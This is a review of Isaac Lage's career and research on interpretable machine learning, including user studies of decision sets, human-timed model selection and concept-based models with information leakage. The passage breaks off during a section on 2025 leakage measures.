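# Isaac Lage: career and research on interpretable machine learning

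## Education, academic posts and collaborators

Isaac Lage is an assistant professor of computer science at Colby College, a liberal arts college in Maine, and studies how people use explanations of machine-learning models. These models learn from past cases to make predictions about new ones, such as whether a patient will soon return to the hospital. Many models combine their inputs in ways that nobody can follow by inspecting them, so researchers attach an explanation, such as a few if-then rules or a small decision tree. Throughout this work, Lage has studied which explanations people can use and how researchers can train models to provide them.

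Lage earned a first degree in computer science and in social and cultural analysis from New York University (NYU) in 2016, graduating summa cum laude, with high honors in computer science and the university's prize in the subject, according to Lage's CV. Lage then spent a year researching health data at NYU and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) under the computer scientist David Sontag, predicting hospital readmissions from electronic health records and modeling how multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, progresses. Lage used medical records again in two 2022 papers on antidepressant treatment.

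### Harvard and three collaborators

In 2017 Lage began a doctorate at Harvard under Finale Doshi-Velez, a computer scientist who had done postdoctoral work at Harvard Medical School and who leads the Data to Actionable Knowledge lab. Doshi-Velez says the lab starts from the observation that AI support almost always covers only part of a larger task. For example, software can find patterns in the data from someone's fitness tracker, but it cannot sleep for them. The lab works on decision-making under uncertainty, probabilistic modeling, and interpretability, which is the degree to which a person can understand how a model reaches its predictions. Most of Lage's doctoral work is on interpretability.

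Been Kim and Samuel Gershman also shaped the early papers, as co-authors of the 2018 paper on training models with human feedback and the 2019 experiments on decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules. Kim, then at Google, also came from machine learning. Kim's MIT thesis, *Interactive and interpretable machine learning models for human machine collaboration* (2015), set out a framework for human-in-the-loop learning, in which people give a model repeated feedback. Its premise was that machines are good at computing over fine-grained data, while people are better at abstracting from experience and applying what they know to new areas. Gershman, a psychologist, co-wrote a 2016 article on how people learn functions, or relationships between inputs and outputs. That work is relevant to explanations because some relationships may come more naturally to a reader than others.

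### What counts as interpretable

In 2017, the year Lage arrived at Harvard, Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* set out the problem that the experiments would take up. It defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...", but researchers had no agreed way to check for it. Some showed that a system was useful in an application and inferred that people must understand it. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as lists of rules, and then wrote algorithms to find the best model in that class. A measure like the number of rules is a proxy for interpretability, computed from the model alone and used as a stand-in for human understanding. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought both groups relied on a notion of knowing interpretability when you see it.

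Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need interpretability because designers often cannot write down everything they want from a system. Nobody can list every situation in which a car might fail, or every way in which a lender might discriminate. If people can follow the system's reasoning, they have some chance of catching what the specification left out. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish this incompleteness from ordinary uncertainty, which people can measure and reason about. They also accept that some systems, such as those that sort mail by postal code, need no explanation, because mistakes have minor consequences or because people have come to trust them through long use.

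The tutorial *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Kim and Doshi-Velez, 2017) described models that predicted deaths among pneumonia patients and yielded the rule that asthma lowers the risk. Doctors regard pneumonia patients with asthma as high-risk and treat them aggressively, which would explain why they did well in the records. A hospital that relied on the rule might give those patients less care. A doctor who can read the rule will quickly spot this problem, which an accuracy score would not reveal.

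Doshi-Velez and Kim then sorted the ways of testing an explanation into three levels. For example, a bank might use a model that approves or refuses loan applicants and shows its reasoning as a set of rules.

- **Functionally grounded evaluation** uses no people. The researcher counts the rules and prefers the model with fewer.
- **Human-grounded evaluation** uses real people and a simplified task. Members of the public read the rules, look at an invented applicant and say what the model will decide.
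- **Application-grounded evaluation** uses real people doing the real job. A lawyer looks for discrimination in the bank's decisions, and the researcher checks whether the explanations help the lawyer find it.

The second and third levels are user studies, experiments that measure how people perform with a system or an explanation. They cost more than counting rules, and the third costs the most because lawyers and doctors are expensive and hard to recruit. But counting rules is a sensible way to compare models only if user studies have already shown that fewer rules are easier to follow. Doshi-Velez and Kim left open which properties of an explanation matter to readers, though they suggested candidates, including the number and form of its "cognitive chunks", their term for the basic units of an explanation. In Lage's experiments, the term means, more narrowly, a combination of input conditions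 that acts as one new concept.

Doshi-Velez and Kim call the loan task in the middle level forward simulation, and this kind of task became central to Lage's experiments. A participant gets an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output. The answer counts as correct if it matches the model's output, even when the model is wrong about the applicant. The task is useful because it isolates the participant's understanding of the model, but for the same reason, a high score does not establish that the explanation would help anyone make a better loan decision.

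### Fellowships, an internship and teaching

A National Institutes of Health training grant supported the doctorate from 2017 to 2019, followed by a National Science Foundation (NSF) Graduate Research Fellowship from 2019 to 2022. According to Lage's CV, the 2018 paper with Kim and Gershman was among the 3.5% of submissions given a spotlight talk at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The 2019 experiments won an honorable mention for best paper at HCOMP, a conference on human computation and crowdsourcing. One of the 2022 depression papers was an editor's choice at the *Journal of Affective Disorders*.

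In the summer of 2020, Lage interned at Microsoft Research under Ece Kamar, working on optimizing explanations for teams of people and AI systems. This aim differs slightly from making a model easy to simulate, because a team's success depends on how well the person and the system perform together.

While a doctoral student, Lage was a teaching fellow for a Harvard course on interpretability in 2019 and gave guest lectures there in 2021 on how to evaluate interpretability with people. In spring 2022 Lage was the instructor for Statistical Pattern Recognition, a core machine-learning course at Tufts University with about 30 students. Lage then held a pedagogy fellowship in Harvard's engineering school in 2022–23, training 35 to 40 new teaching assistants each semester.

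### Colby College and research since 2023

Lage joined Colby in autumn 2023, after finishing a doctorate at Harvard. According to the college's announcement, *Fourteen Teachers-Scholars Join Colby's Faculty* (Meader, 2023), Lage develops models whose predictions users can understand, as well as formal ways for users to give those models feedback. The goal is for person and machine to predict better together than either could alone. The announcement also mentions a planned two-course sequence on human-centered machine learning, covering how to build such systems and how to evaluate them with user studies.

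The *Isaac Lage* page of the publication database csauthors lists one paper a year from 2023 to 2025. The 2023 paper is about how information about a model's uncertainty affects the decisions people make with the model. It began as a 2020 manuscript on which Lage had a mentoring role. The other two papers belong to a newer project that starts from a weakness of explanations.

In *Towards Integrating Personal Knowledge into Test-Time Predictions* (2024), Lage, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez imagine a family flagged for follow-up by child protective services because of a child's aggressive outbursts. A mood disorder explains the outbursts, but the diagnosis is missing from the model's data. The family would learn from an explanation that the outbursts drove the prediction. To use this, they would need to know that such a diagnosis should lead to psychiatric care rather than an agency visit, and most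 families don't know how agencies decide. The paper instead proposes "human feature integration", in which the system asks the family about the diagnosis and works out the new prediction itself.

Choosing the questions is hard because different people need different ones and will answer only so many. Lage and colleagues treat this as an optimization problem. For each person, the system should choose the set of at most B questions that minimizes its prediction error, averaged over the possible answers to the questions it doesn't ask. No system can calculate that error for a new person, whose true outcome is still unknown, so the trial version chooses, one at a time, the question whose answer should most reduce the prediction's uncertainty.

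They tested this on two datasets, guessing a recipe's cuisine from its ingredients in one and a bird's type from its attributes in the other. In each they held back some features, such as the birds' colors, to stand in for things only a user would know. Adding all the held-back features raised the F1 score, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect, by 0.18 for recipes and 0.26 for birds. With the better of two versions of the method, ten questions achieved at least half of each gain. Tailoring the questions to each case also helped. For recipes, ten tailored questions gave a score of 0.30, compared with 0.26 when every case got the same ten. For birds, the two approaches scored about the same for the first six questions, after which the tailored questions did better.

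The answers in these experiments came from the datasets, though, not from people. During training, the method had access to the held-back features, which a hospital or agency would have to pay to collect. Lage and colleagues also take the results as evidence that an algorithm may choose questions better than users would. That claim seems weaker to me than the rest, because they compared the method with two simple algorithms and not with users.

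A follow-up, *User Studies in Human-Feature-Integration*, used studies with people to examine the assumptions behind the method, including the assumption that users have the relevant information about themselves. Li, Lefebvre and colleagues published it as a workshop paper in 2025, with Lage as last author.

### ARIA and Maine-FOREST

Lage also takes part in two large NSF-funded projects. The AI Research Institute on Interaction for AI Assistants (ARIA) aims to develop trustworthy assistants for mental and behavioral health. Brown University (2025), which leads the institute, announced the $20 million grant in July 2025. The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick directs the work, which spans computer science, cognitive science, law and philosophy. Pavlick has said that the institute will also ask which systems should not be built. ARIA's *Advancing AI that improves human wellbeing* lists research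 on simulators of human behavior for stress-testing assistants before release, and on how trust develops as a person uses an assistant.

Colby's principal investigators are Lage, the psychologist Veronica Romero and the college's Davis Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Keyes (2025), in *Davis Institute for AI to Participate in Major NSF Grant*, says Lage's task is to find ways to instruct assistants so that their responses match the recommendations of the mental health and medical communities. Lage told Keyes that the Davis Institute was "a huge reason I came here".

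Maine-FOREST is a $7 million project, led by the University of Maine, to support the state's forest economy. Colby's share is $1 million. Leskiw (2025) explains in *Advancing Maine's Forest Economy* that the Colby team, led by the environmental scientist Justin Becknell, is combining field measurements with laser scans to train an AI system to estimate what grows on a given piece of land. The team hopes to put the results on an online map, where the owner of 100 acres could click on the property and see estimates of its carbon stocks, tree diversity and timber volume. Lage's job is to design and evaluate the interface and to find out how well the data products work for the public. That would bring the research close to application-grounded evaluation, with landowners making decisions about their own land. Leskiw reported in October 2025 that data collection and development would likely take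 two or three years before the team began building the interface, so such an evaluation is probably some way off.

The Davis Institute for AI's profile *Isaac Lage*, dated May 2026, lists both projects and Lage's 2026–27 faculty sabbatical fellowship, in which a Colby professor spends part of a sabbatical working with the institute. It also lists explainable AI and "AI-assisted decision making under partial information" among Lage's current interests.

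## Experiments on which explanations people can follow

To help people follow a decision set, a researcher can simplify it in ways such as using fewer rules, shorter rules, fewer invented concepts or less overlap between rules. Each simplification may make the model less accurate, so Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) set out to measure which ones matter most to a reader in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They presented a shorter version, *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), at HCOMP in October 2019. Lage, Emily Chen, Jeffrey He and Menaka Narayanan are joint first authors of both papers. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reported an earlier round of experiments in February 2018. Lage's six co-authors on the 2019 papers wrote it without Lage.

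### The three tasks

Participants read about aliens whose food preferences a machine-learning system had supposedly worked out. The system's reasoning appeared as a decision set. Here is a simplified example in the same style:

- If the alien is coughing or checking the news, the weather is windy.
- If the weather is windy and it is the weekend, the alien wants fruit and grains.
- If the weather is windy and the alien is laughing, the alien wants vegetables or dairy.

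In the simulation task, the participant predicts what the system will recommend. For example, if the alien is coughing on a weekend, the correct answer is fruit and grains, because coughing means windy weather and the system recommends those foods on windy weekends.

In the verification task, the participant sees a suggested meal, such as an apple and rice, and decides whether it would satisfy the alien. An on-screen dictionary lists apples as fruit and rice as a grain, so this meal would.

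In the counterfactual task, one observation changes and participants judge whether the alien's satisfaction with the same meal would change. If "weekend" becomes "laughing", the third rule applies and the alien now wants vegetables or dairy. The apple and rice no longer satisfy it, so the answer is yes. People ask this kind of question when they check a model for fairness, for example whether it would have made the same prediction for someone of a different race.

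"Windy" in this example is a cognitive chunk. It is explicit because the first rule names it. To make it implicit, the researcher deletes the first rule and writes "coughing or checking the news" wherever "windy" appeared. The set then has fewer but longer lines.

### Six experiments

Nobody has prior beliefs about what aliens eat, so participants had to rely on the rules. Lage and colleagues told them that every question involved a different alien, to discourage them from carrying conclusions over from one question to the next. A clinical version replaced foods with medicines and settings with symptoms, so that a mistake would feel more serious. The invented drugs had names that made them easy to sort. The antibiotics, for instance, all started with A (Aerove, Adenon and Athoxin).

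There were six experiments, three in each domain. One varied the size of the decision set (2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each rule's output). Another varied the number of chunks (1, 3 or 5) and whether they had names. The last varied how often the observed conditions appeared in the rules, from two to five times. Each participant took part in only one experiment and answered all three kinds of question at every level of complexity.

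Lage and colleagues recruited 150 people for each of six experiments through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, between July and December 2018. They analyzed data from 367 of these 900 recruits. They told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, then recorded response times, accuracy and a rating of how hard each explanation was to use.

### What slowed people down

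For each experiment, Lage and colleagues fitted a regression to estimate how many seconds each change to the decision set added. They used only the times for correct answers and subtracted each participant's average, so that differences between fast and slow readers would not obscure the results.

| Change to the decision set | Clinical domain | Recipe domain |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 s | +1.0 s (not significant) |
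| One more output term | +2.4 s | +1.6 s (not significant) |
| One more chunk | +6.0 s | +5.9 s |
| Leaving the chunks unnamed | −13.0 s | −7.9 s |
| One more repetition | +1.9 s (not significant) | +0.9 s (not significant) |

Going from one chunk to five should therefore add about 24 seconds (4 × 6), while going from two lines to ten should add only 8 or 9. Part of this gap probably comes from the experiment's design, because participants needed every chunk in a set to reach the answer but could often scan past an extra line that did not apply.

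Complexity had no significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they had asked participants to put accuracy first, so people took longer over hard questions instead of getting them wrong. In five of the six experiments, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer counterfactual questions than simulation questions, and got significantly more of them wrong.

Earlier methods for learning decision sets penalized overlap between rules, which in effect limits repetition. Because repetition had only a small effect, Lage and colleagues suggest paying more attention to length and to how a model introduces new concepts.

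Some of these results appear under different domains in the study's text and tables. In the text, extra lines and output terms slowed people significantly only in the recipe domain, but in the tables those effects are significant only in the clinical domain. Because the study ran 66 tests, the threshold for a p-value (the chance of seeing so large an effect if there were none) is about 0.0008 instead of the usual 0.05. The p-value for an added line is 0.00001 in the clinical column and 0.003 in the recipe column. The domains are also reversed for the finding that people rated unnamed chunks easier to use and for some of the differences between tasks.

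The HCOMP version has the same text and numbers, so the discrepancy remains. A single swap of labels, in either the text or the tables, would explain all of these cases. The main conclusions still hold because the effects are in the same direction in both domains, but the study is poor evidence for any difference between low-stakes and high-stakes settings.

### Why naming a chunk did not help

Lage and colleagues found that people were faster when the chunks had no names, by about 8 seconds in the recipe domain and 13 in the clinical one. Narayanan and colleagues had already found gaps of 15 and 12 seconds. Lage and colleagues had expected names to save time. In an example from the psychologist George Miller's work on memory, the letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA.

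Naming a chunk adds a line to the decision set, but the extra lines can explain only part of the delay. The sets had three chunks on average, and three more lines at roughly a second each would add 3 or 4 seconds. Lage and colleagues suggest that the definitions may have made the set harder to scan, or that people would rather work out an answer in one long line than in two short ones.

Each name also appeared only twice, so readers had few chances to make up the time they spent learning it. The names grouped things that readers had no reason to associate, such as coughing and windy weather, whereas an abbreviation like "CIA" refers to something they already know. A name might well save time for a doctor who reads "diabetic" in place of a list of test results. Lage and colleagues propose testing whether familiar or frequently used concepts reverse the result.

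### Are there common design principles?

Because the patterns held across tasks and domains, Lage and colleagues conclude that there may be common design principles for interpretable systems. The agreement between domains is weak support for this, because both used the same logical structures with different words, whereas real loan and medical models would differ in much more than vocabulary. The tasks are also closely related. Lage and colleagues think people probably simulated the model first to answer the verification and counterfactual questions. If so, anything that slows simulation should slow all three tasks.

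The 2018 experiments are a better check because they had different recruits and different levels of complexity, though they used only the verification task. Narayanan and colleagues found that each extra line added 3.3 to 3.8 seconds, about three times as much as in 2019. Each extra chunk added 4.6 seconds in the clinical domain and 8.4 in the recipe domain. At the clinical rates, going from two lines to ten would add 26 seconds and going from one chunk to five would add 18, which reverses the 2019 ranking. Repetition also slowed people significantly in the recipe domain. So it seems too early to say that new concepts burden readers more than length does. Unnamed chunks had an advantage in both rounds.

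Lage and colleagues also wrote the decision sets by hand, so that they could vary one property at a time while imitating the rules that algorithms learn. They wrote just one set for each combination of levels and reused it for all three tasks with the words shuffled. If the set with five named chunks happened to be awkward for some other reason, that would appear in the regression as an effect of the chunks.

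Lage and colleagues excluded 533 of the 900 recruits, six for taking more than five minutes on a single question and the rest for failing the practice questions. They argue that systems like these are for trained experts, that they could not realistically train people thoroughly online, and that the practice questions selected people who could already handle logic. They add that researchers should study whether Mechanical Turk workers can stand in for experts at all. The filter makes sense for a study of capable readers, but it may have removed the people whose accuracy would have dropped most with complex rules. The results therefore provide little evidence about the general public, including the landowners who are to use the Maine forest map.

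Every participant received $3 for a session that took 19 minutes on average, so faster answers meant a higher hourly rate. Lage and colleagues acknowledge that this could be why people gave better ratings to the explanations they could use quickly.

The artificial tasks kept participants from relying on prior knowledge, but they also left out the decisions that explanations are supposed to improve. Lage and colleagues say that future work must connect performance on these tasks to real ones, such as finding a model's errors or deciding whether to trust it.

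### Later studies with real data

In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim asked 340 participants to predict the outputs of models trained on real data about wines and mushrooms, using rules in a decision tree, numerical weights, or both. Counterfactual questions were again harder, and complexity again had no significant effect on accuracy. But the better format depended on the data. With the explanation in view, people predicted 78.7% of the mushroom outputs correctly from rules and 65.6% from weights. On counterfactual questions about wine, they were right 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules. If the choice between rules and weights depends this much on the dataset, general design principles may be able to cover only how to write good rules, not when to use them. Exclusions were again heavy, with another 300 recruits failing the comprehension questions.

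*The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) reports the closest follow-up experiment on chunks. Its 99 participants learned to classify invented flowers, mushrooms and cacti from explanations, then classified new examples without explanations. Some explanations grouped details that led to the same result, such as "water or mud", without naming the group. People who saw these made fewer errors than people who saw every detail separately. Explanations that both grouped details and removed irrelevant ones led to faster answers as well.

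This fits the 2019 finding that people can use a chunk without a name, though Saribatur and colleagues did not compare named groups with unnamed ones. Their sample was also small, with only 19 people in the condition that showed every detail.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

Someone using a model to make a decision needs to notice when it is wrong, which the simulation task does not test. Recent studies suggest that explanations often don't help with this. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to judge whether a person's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. All of them saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, and some also saw its written explanation. The explanations did not significantly change accuracy, but they made people follow the AI more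 often, whether it was right or wrong.

However, the task seems to matter. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people visual puzzles and revealed the AI's help in stages. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when people saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) when they saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation.

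On logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, the explanations were much more useful. People who saw explanations written by ChatGPT-5 got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only its answers. They also did better than the AI alone, which got 60% right. The explanations may have helped here because a reader can check a verbal argument step by step. Even so, people corrected fewer than half of the AI's mistakes, and each group had only 20 members.

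These tasks are closer to real decisions than the task of feeding aliens, but most participants in such research are still not experts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of studies on how people rely on AI, found that most of the studies recruit crowd workers.

### Explanations from language models

The decision sets in the 2019 experiments were supposed to be the model's actual reasoning. A language model's explanation of its own answer is further text and may not reflect how the model reached that answer, but it can still help people predict the model's other answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed people a model's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a related one. People predicted better when they also saw the model's explanation. When other language models made the predictions,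 the size of the gain depended heavily on how Hong and Roth had constructed the related question.

Newer models also produce long reasoning traces, the intermediate text they write before answering. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati had 100 people rate traces from the model DeepSeek R1, summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, and short traces that an algorithm had generated to be correct. The raw R1 traces got the worst ratings on every measure. They scored 4.65 out of 5 for mental demand, while the other three types all scored below 3. Yet training smaller models on the raw traces gave the best accuracy in three cases out of four, so the most useful text for training may also be the hardest to read.

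In a controlled study of *ReTrace* (2025), a system that turns reasoning traces into interactive diagrams, people understood the reasoning more accurately and with less perceived effort than they did from raw text. These results fit the general finding that longer explanations take more work, but they don't show whether the effects of lines and chunks measured in 2019 carry over to ordinary prose.

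Running studies with people is expensive, so some researchers now use language models in place of human participants. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that this can fail because the models may not use the explanation. They gave a language model a description of a classification task and the names of the categories, but no explanations or examples, and it correctly predicted more than 70% of another model's outputs on several datasets.

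When Poché and colleagues hid the category names, the best-scoring explanations were ones that simply revealed the names. Lage and colleagues had invented the aliens to prevent a similar problem with people, who might otherwise have answered from what they already knew about food or medicine.

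## Building models from people's responses

The decision-set experiments measured how the form of an explanation affects its readers. In related work, Lage and several co-authors used people's responses during training to help select the model. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) timed people as they worked with a series of models, and searched for one that was both accurate and quick to follow.

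### Timing people to choose a model

Researchers who want an interpretable model usually optimize a proxy, such as the number of nodes (branching points and endpoints) in a decision tree. But the proxy may not suit the people who read the model. Lage and colleagues cite a case in which doctors preferred longer trees to shorter ones.

Their alternative starts from a standard objective. Among the candidate models M, choose the one that maximizes

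p(X|M) × p(M)

The first term, the likelihood, measures how well M fits the data X. The second, the prior p(M), sets how strongly to favor M regardless of the data. Penalizing large trees amounts to using a prior that favors small ones. Lage and colleagues replaced that kind of formula with a measurement of how quickly people can do the simulation task with M, with faster times giving a higher p(M).

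A computer can check a model's accuracy cheaply, but every value of p(M) requires a user study. The method therefore does the cheap part first:

1. Train many different models and keep those that pass an accuracy threshold. All of these count as fitting the data equally well.
2. Time people as they predict the outputs of one model.
3. Use a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates unknown values from similar known ones, to predict response times for the models that nobody has tried.
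4. Choose the next model to test, and repeat.

The human-interpretability score turns the times into a value for p(M). For each input, it is a maximum time minus people's average response time, or zero if they took longer than the maximum. The model's prior is proportional to its average score over the inputs. Here is an example with invented times and a maximum of 60 seconds, in which people use two trees to classify three mushrooms:

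| Input | Tree A: time | Tree A: score | Tree B: time | Tree B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom 1 | 15 s | 45 | 10 s | 50 |
| Mushroom 2 | 20 s | 40 | 14 s | 46 |
| Mushroom 3 | 25 s | 35 | 75 s | 0 |
| Average | 20 s | 40 | 33 s | 32 |

Tree B is faster for two of the mushrooms, but tree A has the higher average score. If both pass the accuracy threshold, the method ranks tree A higher.

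To choose the next tree to test, the method subtracts the uncertainty of each tree's predicted response time from the prediction and picks the tree with the lowest result. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that one tree has a predicted time of 20 seconds, give or take 2, and another has 25, give or take 10. The results are 18 and 15, so people try the second tree next. It will probably be slower, but it could be much faster. The Gaussian process treats two trees as similar if they rely on the same features to a similar extent.

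Neural networks are too complex for people to simulate directly, so the method fits a small decision tree that imitates the network near one input, and people would simulate that tree instead. Lage and colleagues tested this version only with computed proxies in place of people.

### Ten rounds with researchers

In simulations with four proxies, the best model by one proxy could rank far down the list by another, so the choice of measure matters. Computing the right measure on a small sample of inputs could also work better than computing the wrong one on many, which is encouraging for user studies because people can only look at a few examples.

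For the experiments with people, Lage and colleagues trained 500 decision trees on each of two datasets, one for predicting whether mushrooms are edible and one for predicting from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Nine machine-learning graduate students and postdocs took part in the mushroom experiment and seven in the census experiment. In each of ten rounds, they answered eight questions about one tree. They then did the same for two comparison trees that scored best on proxies.

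Average response times fell over the ten rounds to about the level of the comparison trees. Practice probably explains only a little of this, because when one person took the same quiz ten times, the last attempt was about 2 seconds faster per question than the first.

The search had no access to the proxy scores, but it moved toward different proxies on the two datasets. For mushrooms it ended with a tree that had the fewest nodes and shortest paths, and for the census with one that had the fewest features. Lage and colleagues suggest that different notions of interpretability matter for different datasets. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because they ran the search only once per dataset and none of the differences were statistically significant. A different starting tree or group of participants might have produced a different result. The final trees were also not clearly better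 than the best proxy trees, so the method's main advantage is that nobody has to know the right proxy in advance.

Lage and colleagues had first hoped to use Mechanical Turk but abandoned the plan. Calling the same workers back for every round would have been hard, so each tree would have needed new people, and people varied too much. In a pilot, 33 workers averaged 31.6 seconds on one tree and 24 others averaged 30.9 seconds on another, with standard errors of 2 to 3 seconds. A complete run with groups of this size would have cost about $1,000 and might still not have shown a difference between the trees.

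They concluded that a model's intended users should test it, since they are likely to know the task better and to be more patient. Their own experiment only partly followed this advice, because the researchers who took the quizzes were patient enough to finish them all but were not going to use the decision trees when picking mushrooms.

### Concepts that the user approves

A small decision tree is of little help if readers don't understand its inputs. Hospital records can describe patients with about a thousand codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures, but doctors think in terms of conditions such as anxiety. A concept-based model first turns the codes into concepts like these, then uses the concepts to make predictions.

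Such models usually learn a concept from cases that people have labeled, which for medical records means reading each patient's chart. The learned concept is often a neural network that nobody can inspect. In *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback* (2020), Lage and Doshi-Velez proposed asking people about features instead, such as whether a particular drug is a sign of anxiety. They cite earlier research in which people labeled a feature in a fraction of the time it took to label a case.

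In their method, each concept is a list of features. The rule for concept j is

c_j = 1 if A_1j·x_1 + A_2j·x_2 + … + A_Dj·x_D ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise

where x_i is how often feature i appears in a record, A_ij is 1 if feature i is on the list and 0 if it is not, and D is the number of features. In other words, the concept is present if anything on the list appears even once. A logistic regression then gives each concept a weight and combines them into a prediction.

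The user starts each list by naming one feature. The algorithm proposes more, one at a time, and the user accepts or rejects each. For every proposal, the algorithm shortlists the 5% of features that would most improve the predictions, then picks the one the user seems most likely to accept, based on their past answers about features that tend to appear in the same records.

Suppose a doctor starts the anxiety list with "generalized anxiety". The algorithm proposes lorazepam, a drug for anxiety, and the doctor accepts it. It then proposes "other insomnia". Adding it might improve the predictions, because anxiety and insomnia can have similar effects on psychiatric outcomes, but insomnia is a different condition and the doctor rejects it. A patient with no anxiety diagnosis and two lorazepam prescriptions now has a total of 0 + 2 = 2, so the concept is present. A patient with only insomnia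 codes has a total of 0, so it is absent.

The doctor can also see where this rule will fail, such as by counting a patient as having anxiety because they took lorazepam once for some other reason. Medical definitions of this type often require a minimum number of codes, a requirement Lage and Doshi-Velez left out for simplicity.

They tested the method on two problems. One was to predict whether a restaurant had a high or low rating from the words in its Yelp reviews, using concepts such as "positive ambiance". The other, related to Lage's later antidepressant research, was to predict whether patients with depression would be prescribed an antipsychotic within a year of their first antidepressant. The algorithm made ten proposals per concept. The table gives the share of correct answers, first for whether each concept was present and then for the final prediction. Guessing would get about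 half of the final predictions right.

| Method | Yelp: concepts | Yelp: prediction | Psychiatric: concepts | Psychiatric: prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lage and Doshi-Velez's method | 0.707 | 0.780 | 0.778 | 0.606 |
| Asking users to label cases | 0.612 | 0.753 | 0.598 | 0.581 |
| Interactive topic model | 0.596 | 0.811 | 0.648 | 0.611 |
| Random forest, without concepts | – | 0.935 | – | 0.670 |

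Lage and Doshi-Velez's method came closest to the intended concepts in both cases. The topic model, which groups words that occur together, had "vegas" among its top words for food texture. But all the concept-based methods predicted less accurately than the random forest, which combines 200 decision trees and is too large for a person to follow. On Yelp, the drop in accuracy from 0.935 to 0.780 means about 15 more mistakes per 100 restaurants.

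The users were simulated by a program that accepted any feature on a list Lage had written beforehand, with advice from a psychiatrist for the medical concepts. The program never misjudged a feature. Lage and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that a real user might accept one that sounds right but makes the concept less accurate. The test probably also favored their method because the "true" concepts were lists of features, which is the form the method learns.

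Later research has returned to the question of what to ask people. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training. The reward model uses ten concepts, such as helpfulness and honesty, to predict which of two answers people would prefer. It learned the concepts faster when an algorithm requested the labels estimated to be most informative than when it requested labels at random, but it predicted the preferred answer about as accurately either way. Here too, no people answered the questions, and the labels came from GPT-4o.

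### How concepts leak information

Lage and Doshi-Velez's concepts are either present or absent, and anyone can read the rule. Many other concept-based models use a neural network that gives each concept a score, such as a 0.8 probability that a bird has black wings. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) applied this design to grading osteoarthritis and identifying birds. A user who notices a wrong concept can correct it, and such corrections substantially improved accuracy.

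A score can contain more information than a yes or no, a problem known as information leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark et al., 2021) examined this problem. Lage, Doshi-Velez and Weiwei Pan were co-authors, and the team presented the work at a workshop on explainable AI.

In their clearest experiment, a model had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using just two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the images, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no", and a model that relied on those values should be right 50% of the time. A model using the concept scores was right 69% of the time.

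This works because the scores reflect how much an image resembles a 4 or a 5. A 9 might score higher for "is a 4" than a 0 does, and the second part of the model can use such differences to tell digits apart. Mahinpei and colleagues had trained the concept part first, without reference to odd and even numbers, so the leak occurred even though training had not rewarded it.

Leakage gets worse when an important concept is missing. In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were present, but the model had labels for only two of them. Predictions from the true values of those two concepts had an AUC (the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.875. A model trained on the concepts and the answer together reached 0.999, which it could do only by encoding information about the third concept in its scores for the other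 two.

Leakage misleads anyone who reads the concepts as an explanation. If a model relies heavily on its score for "increased tremors" to diagnose Parkinson's disease, a doctor may conclude that tremors strongly predict the disease in these patients, but the score may be useful because of other information it contains. In the three-concept experiment, the trained model made one concept look more important than it was.

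Mahinpei and colleagues tried three remedies, and none was enough. Training the concepts first had already failed with the digits. Adding a spare, unlabeled score did not reliably capture the missing concept, and making the scores uncorrelated failed because uncorrelated quantities can still carry information about each other.

They also doubted that using yes-or-no values would solve the problem. When they gave a model 100 random, meaningless concepts, it identified even digits 78% of the time from the yes-or-no values and 92% from the scores. They recommended using training methods that minimize the information concepts share, and involving experts more in defining the concepts. They also thought leakage could serve as a warning. If scores predict much better than yes-or-no values, the list of concepts may need changing.

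### Remedies from 2025 and 2026

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) introduces two measures of leakage. The first is how much more a concept's score reveals about the final answer than the concept's true value does. In a hypothetical example, if knowing a tumor's true grade removes 20% of the uncertainty about a patient's outcome and the model's score for grade removes 35%, the leakage for that concept is 0.15. The second does the same for pairs of concepts, such as when a score for a tumor's grade also reveals its stage.

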